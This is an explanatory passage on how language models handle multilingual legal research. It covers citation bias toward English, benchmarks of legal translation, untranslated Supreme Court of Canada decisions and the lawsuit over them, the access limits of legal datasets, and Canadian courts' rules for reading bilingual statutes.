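If a search returns documents in several languages, the model has to choose which ones to cite. *Linguistic Nepotism* (Ki, Carpuat and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a document's language affects this choice. The study started with 270 general questions from a Reddit forum, each with a few relevant English documents. OpenAI's o3 wrote answers with citations, and automatic checks left 792 statements that each had one clearly supporting document.

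Ki and colleagues then showed other models a statement and the documents, and had them predict the number of the document that supported it. They repeated the test after machine-translating only that document, leaving the rest in English. If language made no difference, the models would pick the right document equally often in both tests. The table shows how often four of the six models picked the right one.

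| Language of the supporting document | Llama-3.1 8B | Aya23 8B | Gemma-3 27B | Llama-3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 67.4% | 60.0% | 86.2% | 85.9% |
| French | 62.9% | 48.5% | 79.0% | 77.4% |
| Arabic | 59.5% | 43.2% | 78.4% | 67.3% |
| Bengali | 56.6% | 27.2% | 77.9% | 68.8% |
| Swahili | 53.0% | 22.4% | 74.0% | 67.3% |

Across all six models, accuracy fell on average by 9 points for French and 24 for Swahili. The drop was generally largest when the translated document was in the middle of the list, where models already tend to miss information.

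Lower accuracy may come from poor reading rather than a preference for English, though the result for users is the same. A model that reads Swahili badly may fail to recognize the supporting document even if it has no bias. Translation errors could also contribute, although Ki and colleagues found no meaningful correlation between translation quality and the size of the drop in accuracy.

In a further experiment with 231 questions, models received one relevant and one irrelevant document. Accuracy was lower when only the irrelevant document was in English than when both were. The models sometimes cited an irrelevant document because they processed its language better or were biased toward that language.

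Ki and colleagues also asked the questions in the eight other languages. In 28 of the 48 combinations of model and language, accuracy was highest when the supporting document was in the language of the question and the other documents were in English. So a model might favor English judgments when the Toronto lawyer asks in English and French judgments when a colleague in Montreal asks in French. The two could get different accounts of the same law from the same search results. The experiments did not use legal questions or commercial models, so the size of the effect in legal research tools is unknown.

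### How well models translate legal text

All of these designs depend on translation at some stage, even if the model translates without showing it while writing the answer. Switzerland is a good place to test legal translation because it publishes its federal laws in German, French and Italian. *SwiLTra-Bench* (Niklaus, Merane and colleagues, 2025) contains more than 180,000 pairs of matching texts from laws, court press releases and headnotes (summaries of the legal points in leading decisions).

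Legally trained members of the team scored 200 translations from 0 to 100 for accuracy and completeness, comparing each with the official version. Two people scored each translation.

| Model | Laws | Headnotes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.6 | 89.2 |
| o1 | 89.9 | 84.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, fine-tuned on Swiss legal text | 85.7 | 84.9 |
| MADLAD-400-7B, a translation model | 83.8 | 71.8 |

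These are strong results for models that are almost two years old. Claude and o1 each scored about 5 points lower on headnotes than on laws, and MADLAD scored 12 points lower. Niklaus and colleagues suggest that headnotes are longer and leave more room for interpretation. The experts agreed with each other less about headnotes than about laws. Complete judgments are longer still, and the experts did not score any.

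An average score of 95 doesn't measure how often a translation contains a mistake that could change the outcome of a case. The scores also don't cover Romansh, Switzerland's fourth national language, which has fewer than 50,000 speakers in the country. Automatic scores for Romansh suggest that the best models translated well from the language but much less well into it. A Romansh speaker could therefore ask a question in Romansh and be understood, but get a poor answer in the same language.

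Even a widely spoken language can cause problems if several legal systems use it. In South Tyrol, an Italian province where Italian and German are both official, German legal terms have to fit Italian law. *Let's Tackle This Translation Task* (Di Natale, Chiocchetti and Alber, July 2026) tested models on 250 Italian sentences containing terms with more than one legal meaning. For example, *procedura concorsuale* can mean insolvency proceedings or a competitive examination for a public job. The prompt listed the possible German translations, and the model had to choose the one that fit the sentence.

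The prompt already contained the correct term, which made the task easier than ordinary translation. Without step-by-step reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Flash used the term in 69% of the sentences, and with long reasoning it did so in 87%. GPT-5.1 also reached 87%, the highest score.

Di Natale and colleagues also read the reasoning of two models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-Plus. Both usually treated legal German as a single language, rarely considering that Germany, Austria, Switzerland and South Tyrol use different terms, and sometimes chose a word because it was more common. The written reasoning may not reflect how a model made its choice, but ignoring these differences could lead to wrong citations. For example, the Italian civil code, the *codice civile*, is called the *Zivilgesetzbuch* in South Tyrol. A model that used the more familiar *Bürgerliches Gesetzbuch* would name Germany's civil code instead.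 If it kept the Italian article number, the citation would point to a real article of German law.

French in New Brunswick is in a similar position. The province's private law is common law, while most legal writing in French concerns the civil law of France or Quebec. Models could therefore use civil-law terms when they translate the province's judgments, though none of these studies tested this.

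### A legal term with no equivalent

French law divides property into *meubles* (movables) and *immeubles* (immovables, such as land and buildings). A cow is normally a movable. But if the owner of a farm keeps cows there to work the farm, Article 524 of the French Civil Code applies to them the rules for *immeubles par destination*, things the law treats as part of the land because of their purpose. In a sale or an inheritance, the cows then follow the rules for land.

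Common law has no such category. Its closest concept is the fixture, an object that has become part of the land or building, usually because someone has attached it. Fixtures include a fitted boiler but not a cow.

Suppose an English buyer asks a chatbot whether the purchase of a French farm includes the dairy herd. The search finds Article 524, and the model translates *immeubles par destination* as "fixtures", a word that sounds right in a property sale. Its answer is that fixtures pass to the buyer with the land. The buyer or the model then applies the ordinary English meaning and concludes that the seller can keep the cows. Under the French rule, the herd would normally go with the farm unless the contract said otherwise.

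The citation is correct and the English is fluent, but the answer misstates the law. Keeping the French term and explaining it would have avoided the error. Even an awkward literal translation, such as "immovables by purpose", would have shown the buyer that this was not an ordinary English concept.

Mukk and colleagues tested the models on this rule by asking whether a cow can be real estate. Most of the answers were that cows are movable property and can't be real estate. One relied on an article that concerns only a right of first purchase. The models mostly failed in French too, so translation can't be the only cause. In another answer, GPT-4 translated *arrêté ministériel* as "decree" instead of "ministerial order". A reader might take "decree" to mean a *décret*, which is a different kind of instrument in French law, and search for the wrong document.

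### Machine translation of judgments

In Canada, the debate over AI translation has focused on court decisions. In 2024 the Commissioner of Official Languages called on the Supreme Court of Canada to translate its more than 6,000 rulings from before 1970. According to National Magazine's *AI is not the panacea to translate court rulings*, Chief Justice Richard Wagner estimated that this would take about a hundred translators ten years and cost between $10 million and $20 million. The two estimates are hard to reconcile, since even $20 million would pay each translator only $20,000 a year. Wagner said that the court did not have the money.

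The main arguments for using AI are speed, cost and a shortage of translators. In Our Languages' *Machine translation and AI in legal translation* (2026), Ann Marie Boulanger, a certified translator who teaches at McGill University, describes a severe shortage of qualified legal translators in Canada and notes that software can give lawyers a rough understanding of a large set of documents within minutes, such as before a trial. Demand for translation is also growing. Quebec now requires a French version of certain English judgments as soon as the court files them, and the body that publishes the province's rulings expects this to require about 3,000 pages of translation.

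Accuracy is the most obvious objection. The Supreme Court's registry tried machine translation on several decisions and found errors and inconsistencies. National Magazine does not report the number of errors or which tools the registry used, so the trial is weak evidence about the models of late 2026. The Swiss scores suggest good models were already producing fairly accurate legal translations by early 2025. But judges choose their words carefully, and a small change in the wording of a legal test can matter in later cases.

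Human review would catch many of these mistakes, but reviewers are scarce too. Karine McLaren, a law professor at the Université de Moncton, says that few people in Canada have the necessary training in both law and language, and that checking machine output won't appeal to them until it is as accurate as an experienced legal translator's work. Boulanger adds that less experienced translators may trust a text too readily because it sounds like legal writing. So even if AI saves translators a lot of time, courts could still have to wait for reviewers.

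Confidentiality matters mainly for judgments that a court has not yet released. In *R. v. Pryde*, Judge Dennis Galiatsatos of the Court of Quebec called it "alarming, to say the least" to entrust a sensitive draft to software. Confidentiality is not a reason to avoid translating a published judgment from 1950 with software. A secure tool could reduce the confidentiality risk for drafts, but not the risk of mistranslation.

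Wagner also objected that translations of the old rulings could never be official, because the judges who wrote them are no longer there. This applies equally to human and AI translations, and it limits what any new translation can be used for.

GCtranslate, the federal government's translation tool, was trained on Canadian data managed by its Translation Bureau and uses official terminology, according to the Government of Canada's *Using artificial intelligence for translation purposes*. But Public Services and Procurement Canada's *GCTranslate presentation* lists acts, regulations and orders among the documents in which errors could have serious consequences. The presentation tells staff to review the output carefully and recommends the Translation Bureau's revision service.

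The same approach could work for old judgments. A court could publish a clearly labelled machine translation next to the original, so that French-speaking readers could at least tell whether a case was relevant. Search tools would need to keep the label, or a chatbot could quote the translation as if the Supreme Court had written it.

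## Case law that exists in only one language

Bilingual legislatures normally pass each statute in both languages, but a judge usually writes a decision in only one. Most decisions are never translated because nobody pays for it. A search tool can then find the text of such a decision in only one language, and a model can only have been trained on the text in that language.

### The Supreme Court of Canada's older decisions

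The Supreme Court of Canada has issued its judgments in English and French since 1970. Between 1877 and 1970, it issued about 6,000 decisions without translating them. Judges generally wrote in the language of the oral argument or the language they preferred. Some of these decisions are in French and others contain opinions in both languages, although Global News' *Quebec group unhappy after Supreme Court removes unilingual rulings from website* describes them as English-only.

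One of the English-language decisions is *Saint John Tug Boat Co. v. Irving Refining* (1964), a New Brunswick case about when a person's conduct amounts to accepting a contract. It could matter if the tenant in Moncton paid the higher rent for several months without objecting.

The court put the whole set on its website in 2019. Droits collectifs Québec, a group that campaigns for Quebecers' language rights, complained to the Commissioner of Official Languages. Schmitz (2024) reports in *Removal of untranslated English decisions on website won't end novel lawsuit* that the Commissioner upheld the complaint in September 2024. He found that posting the decisions was a communication to the public, which federal institutions must provide in both languages, and gave the court 18 months to comply. In June 2024, Chief Justice Richard Wagner had argued that the decisions were legal rulings, not communications,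 and that few of them still had much value as precedents because the law had changed so much since the Charter of Rights and Freedoms took effect in 1982.

The group sued the court's registry on November 1, 2024. It asked for a public apology, C$1 million in damages to pass on to organizations that defend French, and official translations of the English-only decisions within three years. A week later, the registry removed the untranslated decisions from the website and referred readers to other databases, which took a source away from English speakers without giving French speakers any translations.

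The registry also promised to translate the most important old decisions, starting in 2025, the court's 150th anniversary. These translations will be unofficial.

The Supreme Court of Canada's *Report of the Independent Committee* (2025) explains how seven legal experts chose which decisions to translate first. They compiled six lists. Three contained the 100 old decisions cited most by the Supreme Court, other courts and administrative tribunals, respectively. The other three contained the 100 cited most in lawyers' written arguments to the court, the 100 opened most on its website, and 23 that more than one law professor named in a small survey.

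Together the lists contained 373 different decisions. The committee recommended the 14 that appeared on at least four lists, then added seven from the top of the citation lists and three that bear on current debates. These 24 decisions include *Saint John Tug Boat*. Seventeen of the 24 are entirely in English and seven are partly in French.

Choosing the most-cited decisions makes sense for human readers, but it may do little for the accuracy of language models. Dahl and colleagues found that models made fewer errors on prominent American cases. These 24 are among the most prominent old Canadian cases, and French-language textbooks and judgments have presumably discussed many of them for decades, so a model is more likely to make errors on the other 99.6%.

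### The Federal Court's ruling

The Federal Court dismissed the lawsuit in mid-2026. The judge, who normally sits on New Brunswick's Court of Appeal, had to decide which part of the Official Languages Act covers old decisions on a court's website (Schmitz, 2026, *Federal Court rules Official Languages Act does not require SCC to translate*).

Part III of the Act requires the courts to release a decision in both languages at the same time if it sets a precedent or is of general public interest. Part IV covers federal institutions' services and communications to the public. Droits collectifs Québec relied on Part IV, arguing that the registry had republished the decisions by formatting them for the web and adding links. The group conceded that it would have had no case if the paper copies had stayed in a vault.

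*“Non”: Federal Court Refuses a $68.9 Million Translation Bill* (2026), a law firm's summary, sets out the judge's reasoning. Part III contains a complete set of rules for judgments, so those rules apply instead of the more general ones in Part IV. Courts presume that a new law applies only to the future unless Parliament states otherwise, and in Part III it does not. Part III's requirement that both versions appear "simultaneously" makes sense only for future decisions. The judge also rejected the argument about republication, because a scan is the same document in a different form.

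Droits collectifs Québec appealed on August 28, 2026, as Vachon (2026) reports in *Traduction d'anciennes décisions*. Unless the appeal succeeds, the court can leave the remaining decisions untranslated.

### What translation would cost

An estimate in the lawsuit put the cost of human translation at C$62.6 million to C$68.9 million for about 30 million words, or C$2.09 to C$2.30 per word. Across 6,000 decisions, that averages 5,000 words and about C$10,400 to C$11,500 per decision.

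| Decisions to translate | Number | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| All untranslated decisions | 6,000 | C$62.6–68.9 million |
| Every decision on the committee's six lists | 373 | C$3.9–4.3 million |
| The committee's final choice | 24 | C$250,000–276,000 |

The estimates in the last two rows are based on decisions of average length. Leading cases are often longer because they contain several judges' opinions, so the real cost would probably be higher. Even so, the court could translate most of the old decisions that people still use for a small fraction of the cost of translating every old decision.

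The estimate is at least three times the C$10 million to C$20 million that Wagner gave in 2024. It fits his staffing figures better, since a hundred translators working for ten years would each cost C$63,000 to C$69,000 a year. But each would translate only 30,000 words a year, or about 130 per working day. That is very slow even with careful legal revision, so the job may need far fewer people than Wagner suggested.

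### French judgments from Quebec

English speakers have the opposite problem with Quebec, where courts write most of their judgments in French. SOQUIJ, the public body that publishes Quebec's case law, translates a selection into English. Its *More about Translated Judgments and Decisions* lists seven participating courts and tribunals, including the Court of Appeal and the Human Rights Tribunal. Since 2018, SOQUIJ has also translated judgments when a party to the case asks. A federal fund supports translations of recent criminal and family judgments of interest across Canada.

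SOQUIJ's page gives no total, but SOQUIJ's Danielle Blondin wrote in 2016 that the organization had published nearly 1,000 translations since 2004, or about 80 a year, in Slaw's *The Influence of Quebec Case Law in the ROC* ("ROC" means the rest of Canada). More than half were of Court of Appeal judgments. A federal grant had paid for extra translations between 2010 and 2012.

SOQUIJ and the courts choose judgments to translate on topics of national interest, such as the Court of Appeal's 2013 opinion on reforming the Canadian Senate. The judge can revise each translation, and either the judge or the court must approve it before SOQUIJ publishes it. This review should make the translations reliable, but it takes time, and most appear weeks after the original.

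Lawyers disagree about how much the rest of Canada misses when Quebec decisions are not translated. In the comments on Blondin's article, a corporate lawyer argued that translation would not help most lawyers elsewhere, because Quebec's private law rests on its Civil Code. Xavier Beauchamp-Tremblay replied that Quebec judges also decide cases under federal laws on crime, divorce, bankruptcy and intellectual property. A third commenter blamed law schools outside Quebec, saying their students see so few Quebec cases that they assume the cases don't matter.

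How much the gap matters therefore depends on the subject. A Toronto lawyer researching a mortgage question may lose little by ignoring Quebec, but one researching the Criminal Code could miss a persuasive ruling on the same section. An AI tool that searches only English text might report that no Canadian appeal court has decided the point when Quebec's has. This wrong abstention would leave the lawyer with no citation to check.

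Quebec's French judgments are also of limited help to French speakers elsewhere in Canada. Tenancy and contract law are mostly provincial, and outside Quebec they follow the common law, on which there are few decisions in French. One indication is a project described in *New Bilingual AI-Generated Summaries Added to Case Law and Legislation Collections* by Lexum, the company behind the technology of CanLII, Canada's main free legal database. The project summarizes decisions in the official language in which they are not available. In Saskatchewan, Alberta and Manitoba combined, it covered fewer than a thousand decisions available only in French. In Yukon, which has about 45,000 people, it produced 3,824 summaries in the second official language, presumably almost all of them French summaries of English decisions.

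New Brunswick does better than most provinces because its language law requires its Court of Appeal to publish decisions in both English and French. Lower courts, which hear most ordinary disputes first, can still publish rulings in only one language.

Even federal court rulings can exist in only one language for a time, because the Act allows the second version of less important rulings to come later. Until the second version appears, a search tool can find the ruling only in the first language. The Federal Court now has to issue precedent-setting rulings in both languages at once, and its chief justice warned in 2024 that this would delay judgments unless Parliament provided more money.

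### What AI developers can use

CanLII has over 3 million documents and is the only free source for many courts. Anyone can read its decisions one at a time, but its terms forbid the bulk downloads that someone building an AI tool would need. Wallace and Rehaag (2025), in *Introducing the A2AJ's Canadian Legal Data*, argue that this restriction leaves the best AI tools to people who can afford commercial databases. They have a stake in this argument because they run a rival open dataset, A2AJ (Access to Algorithmic Justice).

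CanLII has given reasons for its caution. Courts attached conditions when they shared their decisions, and CanLII says it never had clear permission to redistribute them in bulk. It also cites privacy. In 2014, a Romania-based website copied judgments from CanLII, made them appear in search engines and charged people to have their cases removed. Wallace and Rehaag reply that many courts already let users download all the decisions on the courts' websites, but that CanLII has not helped provide such access. In November 2024, CanLII sued Caseway, a legal chatbot startup, alleging that Caseway had downloaded its entire collection.

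Quebec's decisions are especially hard to get in bulk. SOQUIJ refused A2AJ's request for its database, saying that only CanLII, Westlaw, Quicklaw and CAIJ (a legal library service) could have bulk access. Quebec's Court of Appeal ruled in 2000 that everyone has a right to the full text of all the province's court decisions, but access to individual decisions is not enough to build a search tool. Federal decisions are easier to get, because an order from the 1990s lets anyone reproduce them without asking permission, though court websites may have their own terms.

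These differences have shaped A2AJ's dataset, which nearly doubled in size in about a year.

| Source of decisions | Mid-2025 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Federal courts and tribunals | 99,783 | 116,549 |
| British Columbia | 0 | 66,890 |
| Ontario (Court of Appeal only) | 16,951 | 24,061 |
| Nova Scotia | 0 | 17,582 |
| Yukon (Court of Appeal only) | 0 | 279 |
| Quebec | 0 | 0 |
| New Brunswick | 0 | 0 |
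| Total | 116,734 | 225,361 |

Most of the growth came from provinces whose courts work almost entirely in English. Provincial and territorial decisions rose from 15% of the total to 48%, so the share of decisions with a French version has almost certainly fallen. The dataset still has no decisions from the provincial courts of Quebec or New Brunswick. According to CAIJ's *Help and frequently asked questions*, its users can search over 2.4 million decisions through a partnership with CanLII. A2AJ has about 9% as many.

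A2AJ reports its totals by court, not by language, but an older dataset allows a rough estimate of how many Supreme Court decisions exist in only one language. Refugee Law Lab's *Supreme Court of Canada Bulk Decisions Dataset* has about 15,500 texts, each labelled as English or French, so a decision in both languages should appear twice. A2AJ combines the two versions in a single entry and has 10,891 entries for the court. If both datasets cover the same decisions, about 4,600 exist in both languages and 6,300 in only one, which is close to the court's own figure of about 6,000.

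The old decisions remain in A2AJ's dataset even though the court removed them from its website. A2AJ's *Canadian Legal Data* explains how to connect an AI assistant such as Claude or ChatGPT to the data. If the tenant in Moncton did this, the assistant could search thousands of British Columbia rulings, but none from a New Brunswick court. A French search would mostly match federal decisions, few of which concern residential leases. The assistant might then present a ruling from British Columbia as if it settled the question in New Brunswick.

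### Searching in French for English decisions

Until recently, a French search on CanLII did not find decisions available only in English. Bilingual users had to search twice, and people who knew only French might never learn that a relevant decision existed. Lexum's *A New Chapter Begins for Bilingual Legal Research on CanLII* describes a partial solution. A language model summarizes each decision in English and French, and CanLII adds the summaries to its search index, so a French query can find an English decision through its French summary.

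The English text of *Saint John Tug Boat* probably does not contain the words *contrat* or *comportement* (conduct), but a French summary would likely include both. A lawyer in Moncton could then find the decision with an ordinary French search. A summary costs far less to produce than a full translation because the model writes only a short text. The lawyer would still have to read the decision itself in English.

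Lexum began its summaries with Saskatchewan in March 2025 and added more than 88,000 Ontario decisions a week later. The latest round added more than 950,000 summaries of decisions and legislation. Lexum plans to summarize about 30% of the decisions from Quebec, Ontario and British Columbia, because covering all of them would cost too much. It gives priority to decisions that are likely to set precedents. It aims to summarize every decision from the other provinces and territories.

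Under this plan, around 70% of Ontario's decisions would have no French summary. Most of these are presumably routine, but a tenant or a dismissed worker may need a routine decision with similar facts more than a leading case. In the latest round, British Columbia's summaries were only in the original language, so they would not help someone searching in French. That round did not include Quebec, though English summaries of Quebec decisions could help the most lawyers elsewhere.

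A summary also leaves out some of what the decision covers. If a decision deals mainly with unpaid rent and briefly considers whether a notice was valid, its French summary may not mention the notice. A French search about notices would then miss the decision, while an English search of the full text could find it. The summaries therefore only partly reduce the gap in search results.

Lexum reports that users in a December 2025 study valued the summaries mainly for deciding which documents to read. They also trusted CanLII's AI more than general AI tools, partly because it links to the official text. However, Lexum gives no error rate for the summaries in either language, and users' trust does not show that the summaries are accurate. Errors would matter more for people who cannot read the original.

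### Tests on Canadian case law

*CanLegalRAGBench* (Zhao, Taranukhin and colleagues, 2026) tests how well RAG systems answer questions about Canadian case law, but it covers only English decisions. The questions are based on real decisions, many of them from A2AJ's dataset. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote questions that a member of the public or a lawyer might ask about each situation. Law students and a paralegal then researched the answers, which produced 532 questions with expert answers.

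The first ten results from the best search method included 46% of the decisions the experts had relied on, compared with 19% for BM25. These scores probably understate how well the methods work, because experts who reviewed the results for 30 of the questions found that some decisions counted as misses were also relevant.

Zhao and colleagues then measured how many of the claims in each AI answer matched the expert's. Gemini 2.5 Flash and two smaller open-weight models scored 58% to 63% when they received the decisions the expert had used, and 14 to 16 points lower when they had to rely on their own search results. The drop gives a rough idea of what a French speaker might lose when the right decision is hard to find in French, although some of it came from answers based on other relevant decisions.

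The models also made claims that the retrieved decisions did not support. Zhao and colleagues estimate that between 8% and 29% of all claims were hallucinations. The range is wide because not every unsupported claim was wrong. In a sample of 25 such claims from the Gemini system, about 60% were reasonable conclusions whose wording differed too much from the original for the automatic check to recognize them.

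The benchmark excludes Quebec because of the province's civil law, so it also leaves out Quebec rulings on criminal law and other areas of law that apply across Canada. COLIEE, the other Canadian benchmark that Zhao and colleagues list, is also in English. A system's scores on both benchmarks could therefore improve while its French results got worse. Zhao and colleagues call for benchmarks that cover French decisions and Quebec civil law.

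### Hong Kong, Switzerland and India

Hong Kong's case law is divided between English and Chinese. The higher courts worked only in English until the 1990s. Judges can now write in either language, and usually use the language of the hearing. The judiciary translates only selected judgments, so a search in Chinese will miss most of the older precedents, and a search in English may miss recent rulings.

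The Swiss Federal Supreme Court normally writes each judgment in the language of the decision under appeal. A lawyer in Lugano who searched only in Italian would find about one in nine of the federal and cantonal rulings that Stern and colleagues collected. Leading federal decisions also have headnotes in German, French and Italian. These headnotes serve the same purpose as CanLII's summaries and have a court's authority, but they cover only a small share of the case law.

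India's Supreme Court issues its judgments in English and has used translation software called SUVAS since 2019. By late 2024, more than 36,000 of its judgments were available in Hindi, with far fewer in most other Indian languages. The English version remains authoritative. A Hindi search tool can therefore search full judgments instead of summaries, though the text it searches includes any translation errors. A similar project for Canada's old Supreme Court decisions would be about a sixth as large.

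### Measuring fabrication about untranslated decisions

None of the experiments described so far tests whether models fabricate or misstate a decision more often when it exists in only one language than when it exists in two. The effect of a missing translation on these errors is therefore unknown.

AI tools may well make more errors in French about a decision published only in English, because a model would have seen little or no French wording of the ruling in training and a search tool would have no French text to retrieve. But large models can often use what they learned in one language to answer in another, and Alrajeh found no clear difference between English and Arabic questions. The increase in errors could be large for obscure decisions and close to zero for famous ones like *Roncarelli v. Duplessis*, a 1959 decision on the rule of law.

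Canada's change of practice around 1970 offers a way to find out. Researchers could take English-only Supreme Court decisions from 1965 to 1969 and bilingual ones from 1970 to 1974, match them by how often later courts cite them, and ask about each decision in English and French. The results might look like this, with invented numbers:

| Decisions | Correct in English | Correct in French | Gap |
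|---|---|---|---|
| 1965–1969, English only | 50% | 35% | 15 points |
| 1970–1974, both languages | 55% | 50% | 5 points |

A model that is generally weaker in French should show a gap in both rows. The additional 10 points for the older decisions would suggest that the missing French text also has an effect. The two sets of decisions are close in age, so differences in how long textbooks and courts have discussed each set should matter little. To detect a 10-point difference reliably, researchers would need up to about 800 questions in each of the four groups, and so would have to ask several questions about each decision.

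A scoring program would have to accept both "S.C.R." and "R.C.S." as abbreviations for the Supreme Court Reports, because French writers use "R.C.S." even for decisions with no French version. Scorers should also record whether the model identifies a translated quotation as a translation. For example, *Boucher v. The Queen* (1955) contains a well-known English passage stating that a prosecutor's role "excludes any notion of winning or losing". A model that gives this passage in French, inside quotation marks, may convey the meaning accurately but attribute to the judge words he never wrote.

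The old reports could also supply questions that a model ought not to answer. Wallace and Rehaag mention *Milloy v. Kerr*, an 1880 case in which Justice Strong wrote a judgment but lost it before publication. The official report records only that he agreed with the court below. A model asked for his reasons in either language should reply that the report does not contain them.

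## Statutes with two official texts, and what a one-language reading misses

Each New Brunswick statute has two official texts, and a tool that finds either one will seem to have found the law. Suppose, in an invented example, that the English text of a tenancy statute allowed a rent increase after "notice", while the French text required *avis écrit* (written notice). A landlord in Moncton announces an increase only orally. A chatbot that had only the English text could quote the section accurately and tell the tenant that the increase was valid. A court that read both texts would probably require written notice.

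This misstatement is unusually hard to catch because the quotation matches the official text word for word. The automatic citation check that Alrajeh recommends would not flag the answer.

### Equal authenticity

Canada's Constitution requires the federal Parliament and the legislatures of Quebec, Manitoba and New Brunswick to enact their laws in English and French, as *Rebuilding Canada's Bilingual Legislative Tradition* explains. Under the equal authenticity rule, both versions are law, so a court can't dismiss the French text as a poor translation of the English, even if the drafters wrote the English first.

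Sullivan (2010), in *Some Problems with the Shared Meaning Rule*, describes one purpose of the rule as linguistic security, which means people should be able to read the law in their own language and rely on it without learning the other. This works only if the two texts have the same meaning. Sullivan, a law professor who spent nine years with the federal government's legislative drafting branch, considers some discrepancies unavoidable because languages divide up the world differently and drafters make mistakes. Michael Beaupré, who wrote on bilingual statutes, concluded that one language version is incomplete by itself, a view that appears in *Shared and Bijural Meaning*.

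Canadian lawyers work on that assumption. A witness told parliamentarians that lawyers in Quebec and Ontario read both versions when they prepare a case, and can build an argument on a difference between them (openparliament.ca, 2017). Tenants rarely compare the versions, and many could not. A chatbot could do it for them, and including the second version of a typical section would add only a few hundred tokens to the prompt.

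### The shared meaning rule

Canadian courts follow a method that the Supreme Court of Canada's *R. v. Daoust* (2004) sets out:

1. Compare the two versions of the provision and decide whether they differ.
2. If they do, look for a meaning common to both. If one version is ambiguous and the other is plain, the common meaning is the plain one. If neither is ambiguous, or both are, it is normally the narrower one.
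3. Check whether the common meaning is consistent with what Parliament intended, using the ordinary rules of interpretation. These include reading the words in context and in light of the statute's purpose.

If the versions can't be reconciled at all, the court skips the search for a common meaning and relies on the ordinary rules.

In an older case, *R. v. Tupper* (1967), the French text resolved an ambiguity in the English one. The English text of the Criminal Code made it an offence to possess "any instrument for house-breaking", which could mean a tool designed for burglary or any tool that a burglar could use. The French text referred to an instrument *pouvant servir aux effractions*, one that could serve for break-ins. Only the second English meaning fits both texts, so a crowbar counts even though it isn't designed for burglary. A chatbot that chose the first meaning from the English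 text would have wrongly reassured someone carrying a crowbar that the offence didn't cover it.

Where both versions are plain, the method amounts to finding an overlap. Let *E* be the set of situations that the English text covers and *F* the set that the French text covers. The common meaning is then

*common meaning = E ∩ F*

or the situations in both sets. If everything in *F* is also in *E*, the overlap is simply *F*, and the French text prevails unless the third step rules it out.

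### Money laundering at a pawnshop

The owner and the manager of a pawnshop bought goods from an undercover police officer, believing that the goods were stolen. Prosecutors charged them with laundering the proceeds of crime under section 462.31 of the Criminal Code. A Quebec trial court convicted them, but the Quebec Court of Appeal acquitted them. The prosecution then appealed to the Supreme Court.

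Both versions of the section listed forbidden acts, such as using, sending, transporting or altering property, and both required an intent to conceal or convert it. The English list ended with a catch-all that the French lacked. Sullivan prints the two texts side by side. The table shows where they differed and the wording Parliament later gave the French version.

| Part of the offence | English text | French text in *Daoust* | French text since the 2005 amendment |
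|---|---|---|---|
| Manner of acting | "in any manner and by any means" | *de quelque façon que ce soit* (in any way whatever) | Unchanged |
| Giving up the property | "disposes of" | *aliène* (transfers ownership) | *en dispose* (disposes of it) |
| Any other dealing | "or otherwise deals with" | No equivalent | *prend part à toute autre forme d'opération* (takes part in any other kind of transaction) |

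The Court found that neither text was ambiguous and that their common meaning was the narrower French one. It then looked at the legislative history, which showed that Parliament had meant to criminalize every kind of dealing, as the English text did. That should have counted against the French text at the third step, but the Court held that Parliament's intention can prevail only if the text can reasonably support it, and that adding the missing words would amount to amending the statute. If courts could do this, an accused person could not know the limits of criminal liability.

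This left the listed acts, of which the prosecution had alleged a "transfer of possession". The Court held that the person who transfers possession is the one who hands over the goods, not the one who receives them. Buying the goods was therefore outside the offence, and the acquittals stood.

In 2003, an English-only system answering the same question could have found that section 462.31 covers dealing with property "in any manner and by any means". Since buying goods is one way of dealing with them, it could have answered that a pawnbroker who buys goods believed to be stolen, intending to convert them, has committed laundering. The quotation would be accurate, but the Supreme Court acquitted two people on those facts. Even on its own, the English text might not have settled the matter because, as Sullivan notes, a court could have limited the catch-all to acts similar to those on the list.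 The French text would at least have given a reason to doubt the system's answer.

Parliament closed the gap with *Bill C-53* (Parliament of Canada, 2005), which replaced the opening words of the French version. According to the *Legislative Summary for Bill C-53* (MacKay, 2005), any dealings with the proceeds of crime could now lead to prosecution, not just selling them or transferring possession. The current *Criminal Code* (Department of Justice Canada, 1985) records the change as "2005, c. 44, s. 2(F)", where the F means that only the French text was amended.

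The scope of the offence therefore grew without any change to the English list of acts. A database that tracked amendments only in English would have had nothing to update, though its broad answer about the pawnbroker was wrong in 2004 and is probably right today. A model trained on older commentary about *Daoust* may produce the opposite error, that the French version still lacks the catch-all. A good answer has to give both the language and the date of the text it relies on.

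### An immigration case in which the English text was narrower

A French-only reading can fail in the same way. Olga Medovarski, a permanent resident of Canada, received a two-year prison sentence for criminal negligence causing death, and the government ordered her removal. She appealed, but a new immigration statute came into force before the hearing (*Medovarski v. Canada*, Federal Court of Appeal, 2004). The new statute ended appeals like hers unless the person had been "granted a stay under the former Act". The former Act had automatically paused removals while an appeal was pending, so the court had to decide whether an automatic stay counted as one that had been "granted".

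In *Medovarski v. Canada* (Federal Court, 2003), the government argued that the English word "grant" covers only a stay that someone has actively conferred. The French text referred only to being the subject of a stay (*fait l'objet d'un sursis*), which could include an automatic one. Medovarski won in that court but lost on appeal, and the Supreme Court agreed with the appeal court in 2005. The narrower English meaning was common to both versions, and the Court found it consistent with Parliament's aim of removing people convicted of serious crimes.

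A chatbot that read only the French text could reasonably have told Medovarski that her appeal would continue. The case also shows that the narrower text is not always the more lenient one. It helped the accused in *Daoust* because it described an offence, but in *Medovarski* it described an exception that protected people facing removal, so fewer of them kept their appeals.

### Doubts about preferring the narrower text

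Sullivan accepts the result in *Daoust* but not the reasoning. She argues that if Parliament's intention counts only when both texts express it, the narrower text will always prevail, and the third step can't change anything. She also sees no reason to assume that a legislature that stated two different rules meant the narrower one. Pierre-André Côté, whose textbook supplied the steps in *Daoust*, later rejected the preference for the narrower text for the same reason.

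Her example is a customs tariff on imported "lobster", or *homard* in French. The English word can cover rock lobsters, which have no claws, but the French word covers only animals with claws. If a court chooses the French meaning, English-speaking fishers who expected protection from clawless imports will lose money. If it chooses the English meaning, French speakers who avoided catching rock lobsters will have missed an opportunity. Readers of either text would have found nothing in it to suggest that they should check the other.

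Sullivan would therefore presume a shared meaning only when one version is ambiguous and the other is clear. Otherwise, a court would turn directly to purpose and context, and the state would normally bear the consequences of its drafting mistake, which favors the narrower text for crimes and the broader one for benefits. On this view, the pawnbrokers deserved their acquittal because the state can't fairly punish people for conduct that one official text left out.

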